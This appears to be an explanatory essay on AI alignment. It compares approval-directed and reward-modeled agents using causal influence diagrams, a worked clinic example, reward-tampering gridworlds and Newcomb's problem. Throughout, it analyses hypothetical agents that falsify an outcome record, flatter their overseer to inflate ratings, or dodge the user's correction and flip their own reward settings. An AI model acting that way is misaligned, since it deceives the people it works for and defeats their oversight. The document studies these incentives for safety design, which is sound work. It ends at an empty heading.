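# When approval-directed agents are safer than reward-modeled agents, and when the order reverses

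## Approval-directed agents, reward modeling and the diagrams that compare them

Approval-directed agents and reward-modeled agents are two designs for AI systems that take their objective from human judgment, because nobody knows how to write a correct scoring rule for most of the work people want done. An approval-directed agent takes the action its overseer would rate highest, and each rating expresses how useful the overseer expects that action to be in the long run. In reward modeling, developers train a model of human feedback and then train an agent to maximize the model's score. The safety argument for approval is that an agent rated on its actions has less to gain from interfering with the evidence about their results. Whether that argument holds depends mostly on when the human gives the rating and what the agent could do to the human beforehand.

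Suppose an AI assistant manages the refit of a small clinic and updates a dashboard for the clinic's owner. The wiring inspection is running late, and the assistant can hold the plasterers back, let them close the walls before the inspector comes, or let them close the walls and also mark the inspection as done. An approval-directed assistant estimates how highly the owner would rate each option after thinking it over, and picks the option with the highest estimate. It would presumably rank the false entry last. A reward-modeled assistant is trained to bring about whatever a reward model scores highly. That model was trained on the owner's scores for earlier weeks of work, and it gives high scores to closed walls and a green dashboard. Unless the owner's feedback covered a case like this one, the assistant may choose the false entry.

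### Rating actions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval direction in December 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents*, hosted on Arbital, a wiki for mathematics and AI alignment, describes a human overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it, from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh seldom rates any actions himself. Because the ratings are hypothetical, one overseer can supervise many agents, and the imagined Hugh can have much more time than the real one, plus powerful computers, a staff of assistants and "the benefit of hindsight". Hindsight, however, would let Hugh judge actions by their outcomes, which the scheme was meant to avoid.

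Christiano favors rating actions mainly because rating outcomes is much harder for the overseer. Someone who rates outcomes has to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the whole future that an action leads to, and Christiano thought this was probably impractical and unnecessary for the agents people would build soon. The overseer can also become more capable as the agent does, because Arthur might advise Hugh on ratings or help oversee a more powerful successor.

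Another argument for approval-directed agents is that their mistakes are easier to correct. If Hugh is apathetic and rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work and somebody notices. A goal-directed agent given a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from the developers who would fix it. It may also never repair a wrong goal or a bad decision theory on its own, whereas Arthur will change its own design whenever Hugh would approve of the change.

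Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the less skilled of the two limits how well Arthur can act. At chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when other moves would win. In a later essay, also on Arbital, Christiano grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners (which do what the user would tell them to do) and narrow value learners (which do what the user would prefer them to do) as "act-based agents". He accepted that all of them have only as much foresight as their user.

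Christiano also saw a benefit in that limit. He argued that even a crude model of people is enough to predict that they don't approve of being killed, and that a roughly right model leads to actions like asking the user, which fix the remaining errors. Ryan Carey objected in a comment under the essay that a rough model may be enough if the agent samples from the sort of things humans do, but an agent that searches for the top-rated action will tend to find the places where its model of the ratings is wrong. This problem comes from maximizing an estimate, which reward-modeled agents also do, so Carey's objection weakens the case for approval-directed agents without favoring reward-modeled ones.

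How Hugh assigns the ratings also matters, because under a naive rule an overseer who knows more can produce a more reckless agent. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to whichever action was in fact best and 0 to the rest, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur does it. Christiano suggests two fixes, preferably used together. Hugh can reward the choice that was best given the information available at the time, or he can scale the ratings to the stakes, so that needless caution lowers the rating slightly and a collapse lowers it a lot. For example, if a collapse gets 0 and a safe crossing gets 1, giving 0.995 for staying put, whether or not the bridge would have collapsed, is enough to change Arthur's choice.

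### Rating outcomes

In 2018 Leike, Krueger and colleagues set out the other design as a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The user's feedback trains a reward model, which captures what to achieve. Reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error training toward higher total reward, produces an agent that works out how to achieve it. Both processes run at the same time, so the user keeps reviewing records of the agent's behavior and giving feedback while the agent learns.

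The program assumes first that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough, and second that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behavior that leads to it. The clinic's owner can tell whether the finished rooms work without knowing in what order to bring in electricians and plasterers. The agent then has to work out which earlier steps deserve the credit for a result (the "credit assignment" problem), which is how it can come to outperform its user. Leike and colleagues point to Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game. An approval-directed Go player would have made that move only if its overseer could see why it was good. Leike and colleagues also note that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer is no easier than giving one unless the user also asks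 for an explanation.

Christiano and Leike and colleagues seem to make opposite assumptions about whether outcomes are easy to judge, partly because they mean different outcomes. Christiano was worried about an overseer who must evaluate the entire future, while Leike and colleagues mean the state of a task when the user can look at it. The clinic falls between the two. The owner can inspect the paint, but knows about the wiring behind it only through the dashboard. The dashboard is part of the outcome record, which is the sensors, reports or logs from which an evaluator or reward model gets information about what happened. Judging outcomes works well when that record is complete and the agent can't alter it, but problems arise when the agent writes some of the record itself.

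It would be a mistake to think that only one of the designs uses a learned model. Developers can train a model to predict approval too, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, list this among the ways to implement their own approval-based scheme. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning selects an action at step $i$ for the whole stream of rewards that follows,

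$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots,$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. MONA selects it for $r^I_i + r^A_i$ alone, an immediate reward plus the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training each action only on its own immediate score is what "myopic optimization" means. The agent can still act with the long run in view, but that foresight has to come from the overseer's estimate.

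### Reading incentives off a diagram

To compare the two designs without building them, researchers use causal influence diagrams. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where they help people make better decisions. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, used them to work out what a trained system has reason to do. A diagram has three kinds of node:

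- Decision nodes stand for what the agent chooses, such as the assistant's action on Tuesday.
- Chance nodes stand for everything else in the environment, such as the state of the wiring, the dashboard, or what the owner believes.
- Utility nodes stand for the quantities whose sum the agent maximizes, such as the score from the reward model.

Arrows show what can affect what, and they never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. Researchers still use these diagrams. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines them with the same three kinds of variable, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering, manipulation and deception among the problems that researchers have modeled with the diagrams and their extensions.

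The most useful thing to look for is a control incentive. An agent has one on a variable when its decision can affect the variable and the variable can affect its utility. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave the exact definition. Take a variable $X$ and an alternative decision $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility the agent would get if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else went as it did under the agent's real decision. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some situation that can really arise and some alternative $d$ give

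$$E[U_{X_d} \mid \text{situation}] \neq E[U \mid \text{situation}].$$

In words, the agent's influence on $X$, taken apart from all its other influence, makes a difference to how well it does.

Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, so applying the test doesn't require the numbers. In their example, a lecturer who cares about test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so there can be a control incentive on attendance. There is none on student illness, which also affects attendance but isn't affected by the decision. An earlier definition of incentives didn't require a path from the decision to $X$, so it would have credited a chess program with an incentive on its opponent's immediate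 resignation even if the program had no way to cause it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, kept the path test under the name "instrumental control incentive" and used it to redesign a recommender system. A system rewarded for clicks has a path from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks, so it may gain by making users more emotional and easier to predict. Rewarding it instead for the number of clicks a separate model predicts removes the path through the user's opinions. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If the model has learned from its training data how earlier posts changed those opinions, the incentive to change them returns.

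The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. When a path exists, the theorem guarantees only that *some* assignment of numbers to the diagram produces an incentive. Suppose the assistant's choice changes the layout of the dashboard, and the owner's score would drop if the dashboard went blank. The diagram then has a path from the choice to the score through the dashboard. But if none of the available layouts is blank, the assistant has nothing to gain through the dashboard. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, so counting paths is a poor way to measure danger.

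A missing path is better evidence, since no assignment of numbers can then produce the incentive. This assumes that whoever drew the diagram was right to leave out the arrow. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by the need to know the true structure. When the structure is uncertain, they suggest repeating the analysis for several possible structures, which is good advice for approval-directed agents.

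### The missing arrow

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) diagrams the leading safety proposals of the time. It gives act-based agents, which include approval-directed agents, the same diagram as supervised learning, where a system receives a question, gives an answer, and is rewarded according to whether the answer matches a label. The answer does not affect the label. For example, an image classifier can't change what is in the photograph. For the approval-directed assistant, the label is the owner's opinion of the options and the answer is the option it takes. No path runs from the action through the owner's opinion to the reward, so the assistant has no control incentive on the opinion.

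Their diagram of reward modeling has more in it. The reward at step $i$ is

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_1, \dots, D_{i-1}),$$

where $S_i$ is the state of the environment, $D_1$ to $D_{i-1}$ are the feedback collected so far, and $M$ is the reward model trained on that feedback. The feedback in turn is

$$D_i = G(S_1, A_1, \dots, S_i, A_i; \Theta^H),$$

where the $A$'s are the agent's actions, $\Theta^H$ stands for the human's preferences, which the agent can't observe, and $G$ is the process by which the human looks at past behavior and responds. Put the second formula into the first and the agent's behavior in week one turns up inside its scoring rule for week two: $A_1$ affects $D_1$, and $D_1$ affects $R_2$. If the assistant's first report makes a bad week look good, the owner praises the week, the model learns to reward weeks like it, and the assistant collects from then on. (The path test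 covers single decisions, but one can treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision.)

A second path runs from $A_1$ through the state $S_2$ to $R_2$. This path is mostly desirable, because it is how the assistant is rewarded for finishing the clinic. But the state also includes the dashboard, so an assistant that can't influence the owner's feedback can still increase its reward by writing "done" on the dashboard.

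On these drawings approval comes out ahead, and it does so because of an arrow that isn't there. The drawings do not hold everything else equal, however. The reward modeling diagram assumes feedback that keeps arriving while the agent works. A frozen reward model, whose training data were all collected before the agent acts, would lose the path through $D$. The act-based diagram assumes that the label stays independent of the answer, and the same paper has another drawing for the case where it doesn't. There a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless within a week, the company goes bankrupt because people believe the prediction, and the system earns full reward. The only structural change is an arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and with it comes an incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. (Counterfactual oracles, which earn reward only when nobody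 reads their answer, are an attempt to get rid of that incentive.)

Which of the two diagrams fits an approval-directed agent depends on whether its actions change how the owner rates them. Let $r(a)$ be the owner's rating of action $a$. If the agent's actions don't change how the owner rates, the agent picks the action with the highest $r(a)$, and the supervised-learning diagram is correct. If they do, each action $a$ leads to its own rating function $r_a$. An agent that takes this into account picks the action with the highest $r_a(a)$, so it can choose an action because of its effect on the owner.

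The 2014 proposal does not settle the matter. In the version where Arthur learns from examples, Hugh may rate any past action at any later time, and Arthur predicts the rating Hugh will enter. Christiano maintained that Arthur would still make no effort to manipulate these ratings. But he conceded that Arthur's predictions depend on its predictions of its own behavior, and he would not have used this version where the stakes were high. Everitt and colleagues defend their diagram by arguing that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers don't affect the labels, even after deployment, when they may. That is a claim about how training generalizes, which the diagram can't establish.

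### When, what and who first

Three questions determine which arrows belong in the diagram of a particular system.

**When is the score fixed?** With advance approval, the rating is fixed before the action's consequences can affect the evaluator. The owner rates the proposal "close the walls before the inspection" and can't revise the rating later, so nothing the assistant then does to the dashboard can change it. With a reward model, the answer depends on whether the model is frozen or retrained on feedback that the agent's behavior can affect.

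With hindsight approval, the evaluator rates the action after seeing its real or simulated outcome. The rating may well be better informed, but this adds a causal path from the action through the outcome record to the rating. This is why Farquhar and colleagues require that approval not depend on direct observation of an action's consequences.

**Can the agent influence the evaluator?** An evaluator is influenceable if the agent can change its beliefs or preferences before it gives a rating. Requiring approval in advance does not prevent this. If the assistant has spent a month telling the owner that inspections are a formality, the owner may sincerely approve of closing the walls. The proposal itself can also be persuasive. MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, but Farquhar and colleagues say that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source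 of approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well.

The answers can vary independently. An owner who rates in advance may already have been misled, and one who rates in hindsight may rely on the inspector's own certificate, which the assistant cannot alter.

Here, one design is safer than another if it has fewer unwanted control incentives, such as incentives to control the dashboard or the owner's beliefs, or, where numbers exist, if it leads to better real results. Only unwanted incentives count because every useful agent has some control incentives, and the assistant should have one on the state of the clinic. These two standards can conflict, since an assistant with no reason to deceive anyone will still close the walls too early if an ill-informed owner rates that highest.

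## A worked example in which the ranking reverses

Suppose the clinic's assistant can spend the week in one of three ways. It can do honest work, which means waiting for the inspector before the plasterers close the walls. It can falsify the outcome record by closing the walls early and marking the inspection as done. Or it can flatter the owner, spending most of the week on messages about how shrewdly the owner is running the refit and how little a late inspection matters. The example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each option's true value is the score the owner would give it if they knew everything about the week and nobody had manipulated them beforehand. Honest work has a true value of 6, falsifying the record 2, and flattery 1.

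The assistant always takes the action with the highest score. Only the source of the score changes:

| Source of the score | Honest work | Doctoring the record | Flattery | Chosen action | Its true value | Unwanted control incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advance approval, owner out of reach | 6 | 2 | 1 | Honest work | 6 | None |
| Advance approval after the assistant's pitch | 6 | 2 | 8 | Flattery | 1 | Owner |
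| Hindsight approval, record and owner both reachable | 6 | 7 | 9 | Flattery | 1 | Record, owner |
| Frozen reward model reading the record | 6 | 7 | 1 | Doctoring the record | 2 | Record |
| Retrained reward model | 6 | 7 | 9 | Flattery | 1 | Record, owner |

### The graph behind each score

Some influence over the record is welcome, since the dashboard ought to change when the assistant finishes a room. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the welcome influence from the unwelcome kind by writing what the record shows at time $t$ as

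$$O_t = O(S_t; \Theta^O_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state of the environment and $\Theta^O_t$ is the relationship between that state and the record. An assistant that changes $O_t$ by changing $S_t$ is doing its job. If it changes $\Theta^O_t$ so that the dashboard no longer matches the walls, it is tampering. In the table, an incentive on the record means an incentive on $\Theta^O_t$.

With advance approval and the owner out of reach, the owner reads a plain description of the three options on Monday morning, before any contact with the assistant, and writes down a rating for each. The graph has arrows from the action and the owner to the score. It has no arrow from the action to the owner or from the record to the score, so the assistant has no unwanted incentives, but it also has no incentive to influence the state of the clinic. It does honest work only because the owner rated honest work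 highest, so the good result depends on the owner having judged the options correctly.

If the assistant pitches the options itself, it can flatter the owner before the owner rates anything. That adds a path from the action through the owner to the score, and the rating for flattery rises from 1 to 8. The record is still not involved. MONA, from Farquhar and colleagues, has much the same structure.

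With hindsight approval, the owner rates the week on Friday after reading the dashboard. An action can now affect the score by changing the accuracy of the record, so doctoring the record with a false entry scores 7 instead of 2. An action can also affect the score by influencing the owner. Flattery scores 9 rather than 8 because it has had all week to work.

The frozen reward model scores the dashboard, and its training data predate the flattery. In the graph, the action affects the score through the record but not through the owner. After a week of flattery, the dashboard is accurate but shows little, and the model gives it a score of 1. Everitt and colleagues describe a small version of this case, in which an agent on a grid earns reward for the diamonds it can see in a goal area. The agent can see only four squares and can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. It earns the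 most by covering its whole view with pictures and then walking to the goal area.

A retrained reward model scores the week from the same dashboard, but it is also trained on the owner's feedback about that week. Its score here is the one it gives after that update. The graph then has the path from the action to the score through the record, plus a longer path through the owner, the feedback and the model. If flattery delights the owner, the owner's feedback trains the model to score weeks of flattery at 9.

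A path doesn't guarantee an incentive, so the last column of the table needs checking against the numbers. The check is to give one variable the value it would have had under a different action and see whether the score changes, and it confirms both incentives. After a pitch, flattery scores 8, but it would score 1 if the owner were in the state that honest work would have left them in. Under the frozen model, doctoring scores 7, but it would score 2 if the dashboard were accurate.

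Analyzing hindsight approval and the retrained model takes one more step, because the chosen action, flattery, leaves the record alone. The owner passes the test as before, because flattery's score drops from 9 to 1 without the change in the owner. To test the record, suppose a false entry adds the same 5 points to flattery that it earns on its own. A doctored dashboard would then raise flattery's score from 9 to 14. The assistant therefore has an incentive to doctor the record even though it chose to spend the week on flattery, and it would do both if it could.

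### From safer than the frozen model to less safe

Put the frozen reward model between the two extreme forms of approval. Its unwanted incentives include everything in the first set below, plus one more, and the last set includes everything in its own, plus one more:

$$\varnothing \subset \{\text{record}\} \subset \{\text{record}, \text{owner}\}.$$

The sets, from left to right, belong to advance approval with the owner out of reach, the frozen reward model, and hindsight approval. Their true values are 6, 2, and 1. So an approval-directed assistant is safer than the frozen model when the owner rates on Monday but less safe when the owner rates on Friday, although the frozen model hasn't changed. This strict reversal doesn't depend on how strong any of the incentives are.

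The delay has this effect because the owner sees the dashboard and a week of messages before giving the rating. If the owner spent the week abroad with no phone and came back on Friday to read the dashboard, the scores would be 6, 7 and 1. The agent's only unwanted incentive would then be to alter the dashboard, so hindsight approval would tie with the frozen model. Hindsight approval is strictly worse only when the agent can influence the owner as well as the dashboard.

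Comparing sets in this way is robust, but it compares only incentives, not outcomes. If flattery had a true value of 3 instead of 1, the hindsight-rated assistant would still choose it, and the frozen model's assistant would still doctor the record for a true value of 2. The hindsight-rated assistant would then deliver the better week, even though the frozen model would still have fewer unwanted incentives. Which standard matters more presumably depends on whether the concern is this week's refit or what a more capable assistant would do with the same incentives.

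If the rating stays on Monday and the only change is whether the assistant can influence the owner, the comparison is between an incentive to influence the owner and an incentive to influence the record. Neither design's set of incentives contains the other's, so the graphs don't rank the designs. The ranking depends on how strong each incentive is.

Let $b$ be the number of points the pitch adds to the owner's rating of flattery, and $c$ the number of points a false entry adds to the frozen model's score for doctoring. In the table $b$ is 7 and $c$ is 5. Flattery then scores $1 + b$ and beats honest work when $b$ is above 5. Doctoring scores $2 + c$ and beats honest work when $c$ is above 4. That leaves four possible results:

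| | Weak false entry ($c < 4$) | Strong false entry ($c > 4$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak pitch ($b < 5$) | Approval 6, frozen model 6 | Approval 6, frozen model 2 |
| Strong pitch ($b > 5$) | Approval 1, frozen model 6 | Approval 1, frozen model 2 |

Every cell uses the same two graphs. The frozen model does much better when the owner is gullible and the dashboard is hard to fake, and approval does much better when the owner is skeptical and the dashboard is easy to fake. The numbers in the main table belong to the bottom right cell, where both assistants misbehave and the frozen model leads by one point. That lead comes entirely from assuming that doctoring the dashboard does slightly less harm than flattering the owner, so it is weak evidence for any general claim.

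Hindsight approval and a retrained reward model produce the same scores and the same unwanted incentives, because the owner's flattered opinion affects the score in both cases, directly under hindsight approval and through the training data under the retrained model. Advance approval after a pitch creates one fewer unwanted incentive than the retrained model, but both assistants still choose flattery and the week is equally bad. No form of approval in the table does worse than the retrained model. The reversal therefore occurs only when approval is compared with a frozen reward model, and anyone who cites it against approval should check that the reward model in question stays frozen.

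### Which ratings the assistant compares

The bad result after a pitch also depends on how the assistant compares its options. Suppose flattery puts the owner in a good mood and raises all of their ratings by 7. The owner rates honest work, doctoring and flattery 6, 2 and 1 before being flattered, and 13, 9 and 8 afterward. Honest work gets the highest rating in both cases. The assistant chooses flattery only if it compares the unflattered owner's 6 for honest work with the flattered owner's 8 for flattery, which counts the change in the owner in flattery's favor. Christiano's Arthur was supposed to ignore that change and compare all the actions under the same ratings.

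This protects the owner only partly. Suppose the flattery changes the owner's mind about flattery and nothing else, so that a flattered owner rates the options 6, 2 and 8. The assistant doesn't yet know what it will do this week, and it expects to flatter the owner with probability $p$. Its estimate of the rating for flattery is

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p \cdot 8 = 1 + 7p,$$

which is above 6 when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%. An assistant that expects to work honestly will work honestly. One that is fairly sure it will flatter the owner has, by its own estimate, good reason to do so. Both outcomes are stable, and the ratings alone don't determine which one occurs.

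The developers can eliminate the second outcome by using ratings from an owner whom the action never affected. The scores are then 6, 2 and 1 again, whatever the assistant expects itself to do.

### When hindsight approval wins

So far, seeing the outcome has only hurt the owner, but people usually want to see results before they judge them, and in some setups they are right. Suppose the inspector files each certificate with the city and the owner reads it on Friday. The assistant has no access to the city's files, so the record is sealed. Suppose also that the certificate corrects the flattery. An owner who has heard all week that the refit is going brilliantly learns that nobody has inspected the wiring and rates the week accordingly. Hindsight approval then scores the actions 6, 2 and 1. An assistant seeking hindsight approval does honest work, worth 6, while one seeking advance approval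 after a pitch still chooses flattery, worth 1.

The ranking of the two kinds of approval has now reversed. Advance approval after a pitch gives the agent an incentive to influence the owner. Hindsight approval with a sealed record creates no unwanted incentives if the certificate removes every effect of the flattery on the rating.

Sealing the record isn't enough without the correction. If the owner reads an accurate certificate and is still charmed, the scores are 6, 2 and 9, and the assistant flatters. A partial correction may be enough. Flattery originally added 8 points to the hindsight score, and honest work still comes first if fewer than 5 of them remain after the owner reads the certificate. The assistant then still has an incentive to influence the owner, but it is too weak to change the choice.

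How much survives probably depends on whether the flattery changed the owner's beliefs or preferences, because sealed records protect beliefs much better. A certificate can correct a false belief about the wiring. It does little if the assistant has persuaded the owner to stop caring about inspections, because the owner can read "not inspected" and still give the week a 9.

Sealing the record also fixes the frozen reward model. The assistant can no longer make a false entry, so doctoring scores 2 again. The model's scores become 6, 2 and 1, and its assistant does honest work. Hindsight approval and the frozen model tie for first. A sealed record is therefore a reason to prefer hindsight approval to advance approval when the assistant can reach the owner, but it gives approval no advantage over reward modeling.

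*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a training method with a record of this kind. A model predicts events from the information available at one time and earns reward according to how those events turned out. The method filters anything later than the prediction date out of the model's inputs. Language models may help to read the evidence about what happened, but the predictor did not have that evidence. The events are already over when training happens, so nothing the model writes can change their outcomes. The clinic is harder to protect because its outcome depends on what the assistant does, and the owner has to rely on access controls for the city's files.

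In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues doubt that controls such as isolating or encrypting the reward process will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. They prefer designs in which the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. One such design gives the reward function the full history of actions and observations instead of the latest observation. If some fixed way of acting reliably completes the task, there is a reward function over histories that rewards only that way of acting. For the clinic, the history would include the assistant typing "done" on Tuesday with no inspector on site, so the function could score the week low even if the dashboard was green on Friday.

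Everitt and colleagues accept that this solution is mostly of theoretical interest in its pure form, because developers who could write a function rewarding exactly one way of acting could usually program the behavior directly. But it does show that a frozen model has a remedy other than locks. It also brings reward modeling somewhat closer to approval, because the model now scores what the assistant did as well as what the record shows.

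### Newcomb's problem

The two kinds of approval give identical scores if the owner is out of reach on Monday, or if the record on Friday is sealed and fully corrective. But the timing of the rating can still matter when nobody can tamper with anything, as Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, shows.

An agent can take an opaque box alone or take both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The agent cannot change the contents now.

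Evidential decision theory treats the agent's own choice as evidence about what is in the box. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000,$$

while taking both is worth

$$0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The choice doesn't affect the contents of the box, so the probability that the box is full is the same for both options. If that probability is 50%, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. Taking both is also worth $1,000 more at any other probability.

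Philosophers still disagree about this case. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) works through it with the same amounts and the same 1% error rate, and cites a 2009 survey in which 31.4% of philosophers favored taking both boxes and 21.3% favored taking one. The paper also argues that similar problems are fairly common, because the predictor can be far less than 99% accurate. With these amounts, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A predictor may far exceed that accuracy when predicting an AI system, because it might have the system's source code.

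Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, asked what happens when an approval-directed agent faces the boxes. Two decision theories are then in play. The overseer uses one to work out a score, and the agent uses one to work out which action will bring the highest score. Oesterheld proved that the overseer's theory determines the choice if the overseer scores the action by its expected utility without seeing the money. If the overseer sees the money and scores that, the agent's theory determines it:

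| Agent's theory | Overseer's theory | Overseer scores the action | Overseer scores the money observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | One box | Two boxes |
| Evidential | Causal | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

The numbers make the reason fairly easy to see. An evidential overseer who scores the action gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. Those scores are attached to the actions and don't depend on what is in the box, so a causal agent can bring about the 990,000 simply by taking one box. In Oesterheld's notation, with $R$ for the score and $do(a)$ for setting the action from outside so that it carries no evidence about anything else,

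$$E[R \mid do(a)] = E[R \mid a].$$

Under both theories, the way to earn the score is the same, so the agent takes one box whichever theory it follows. A causal overseer scores taking one box at 500,000 and taking both at 501,000, so by the same argument every agent takes both.

Once the overseer can see the payout, the score is the payout, so the agent faces the original puzzle and solves it with its own decision theory. An evidential agent expects a score of 990,000 from taking one box, so it takes one. A causal agent expects $1,000 more from taking both, so it takes both, whatever the overseer believes about decision theory. Oesterheld's own example uses a predictor that is right 90% of the time, but the result is the same at any accuracy for which the two theories disagree.

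After the agent has taken both boxes, an overseer who scores actions and accepts causal decision theory agrees that the agent has probably won only $1,000, and that 11,000 is the right estimate of its average winnings. But if the overseer reports accurate estimates, 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two, the agent takes one box, which the overseer thinks is a mistake. To get the agent to take both, the overseer has to score two boxes at 501,000, far above what they think such an agent will have won. Oesterheld points out that getting the agent to choose correctly is arguably the overseer's main job, so the inaccurate score may be the sensible one.

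The result gives designers a reason besides tampering to fix ratings early. Oesterheld concludes that for the overseer to make the decision-theoretic judgments, they must assign the score before making new observations about the world. This makes the score less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. In the clinic, hindsight approval with a sealed record looked better than advance approval after a pitch, but it also leaves any Newcomb-like choices to whatever decision theory the agent follows.

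Giving those choices to the overseer is an improvement only if the overseer's decision theory is better than the agent's. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many people side with causal decision theory. Half the population carries a parasite that makes people more likely to pet cats, and someone hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is worth 1, having the parasite is worth −10, and petting doesn't cause infection. In their example, 80% of carriers pet the kitten, against 20% of everyone else. Petting is then worth −7 and abstaining −2 under evidential decision theory, compared with −4 and −5 under causal decision theory. An evidential overseer who scores the action would make even a causal agent leave the kitten alone, so the agent would lose the 1 from petting with no effect on its own health.

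Oesterheld's proof covers the two extremes, in which the overseer's estimate depends entirely on the action or entirely on what the overseer observes. Many real overseers would use both, like an owner who reads the proposal on Monday and half of the dashboard on Friday. For such cases, Oesterheld advises making sure that the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory. That may be difficult, since developers don't normally choose a decision theory for a trained agent, and Oesterheld left open which theories existing reinforcement learning algorithms follow. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues have since studied this question in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* for value-based algorithms, which learn how much reward to expect from each action.

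The proof also covers only a single decision by an agent that already has a model of the world. For decisions over several steps, evidential decision theory has two versions, one that treats only the agent's next action as evidence and one that treats its whole plan as evidence. Everitt, Leike and Hutter let the agent look inside the opaque box before choosing. A plan to look and then take one box whatever it sees is worth $500,000 if only the next action counts as evidence, and $990,000 if the whole plan does. An overseer and an agent could both follow evidential decision theory and still disagree about what that plan is worth.

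## Reward models that are fixed and reward models that keep learning

An agent can influence a reward model's training data only if the model keeps receiving feedback while the agent works.

### From an early action to a later score

In Everitt and colleagues' reward modeling diagram, the first action, $A_1$, affects later rewards through the feedback $D_1$. The longer the job lasts, the more the assistant gains through this path. Suppose the assistant loses 3 points in week one by writing a misleading report, because writing it takes time away from the refit, and the owner's praise then trains the reward model to add 1 point to each later week. The assistant gains back 9 points over a ten-week job but only 2 over a three-week job, so it does better to report honestly in the shorter job.

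With a frozen model, the reward in every week is

$$R_i = M(S_i \mid D_0),$$

where $D_0$ is the feedback that the developers collected beforehand. No action can change $D_0$, so the misleading report costs 3 points and brings in nothing, however long the job.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses the terms "offline" and "online" for the same two arrangements in language model training. In the online version, the current language model writes the new responses that developers use to update the reward estimate.

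### Rocks and diamonds

In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues also use a second version of their diamond gridworld, in which the agent gains by avoiding correction. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. The reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in goal}),$$

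where each $\theta$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The settings start out wrong, with $+1$ for rocks and $-1$ for diamonds. If the agent walks onto the user's square, the user corrects both. The grid also has a square for each setting, and stepping on it flips the sign.

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, with room in the goal area for all three, and ignore the time spent walking. Under the wrong settings, the agent earns 2 points per step once both rocks are in the goal area. After a visit to the user, it can earn at most 1 point, for the diamond alone, so it gains by walking around the user. It gains even more if it flips the diamond setting, so that both settings are $+1$, and brings in everything for 3 points. By the designers' standard, that result scores $1 - 2 = -1$.

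The designers assumed that the agent would not walk around the user or step on the settings. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with a reward function as influencing it in a way that violates such assumptions, so identifying tampering requires knowing what the designers assumed.

Their remedies change what the agent maximizes. With one diamond and two rocks, the results are:

| What the agent maximizes | What it does about the user | What it brings in | Worth to the designers |
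| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whatever reward it will receive | Avoids the user and flips the diamond setting | Diamond and both rocks | −1 |
| Its current reward function, anticipating later changes | Avoids the user and the settings | Both rocks | −2 |
| Its current reward function, ignoring later changes | Doesn't avoid the user | Diamond | 1 |
| The intended reward function, which it learns from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible | Diamond | 1 |
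| The reward function that a fixed safe policy would have led to | Predicts the user's correction | Diamond | 1 |

### Optimizing the current reward function

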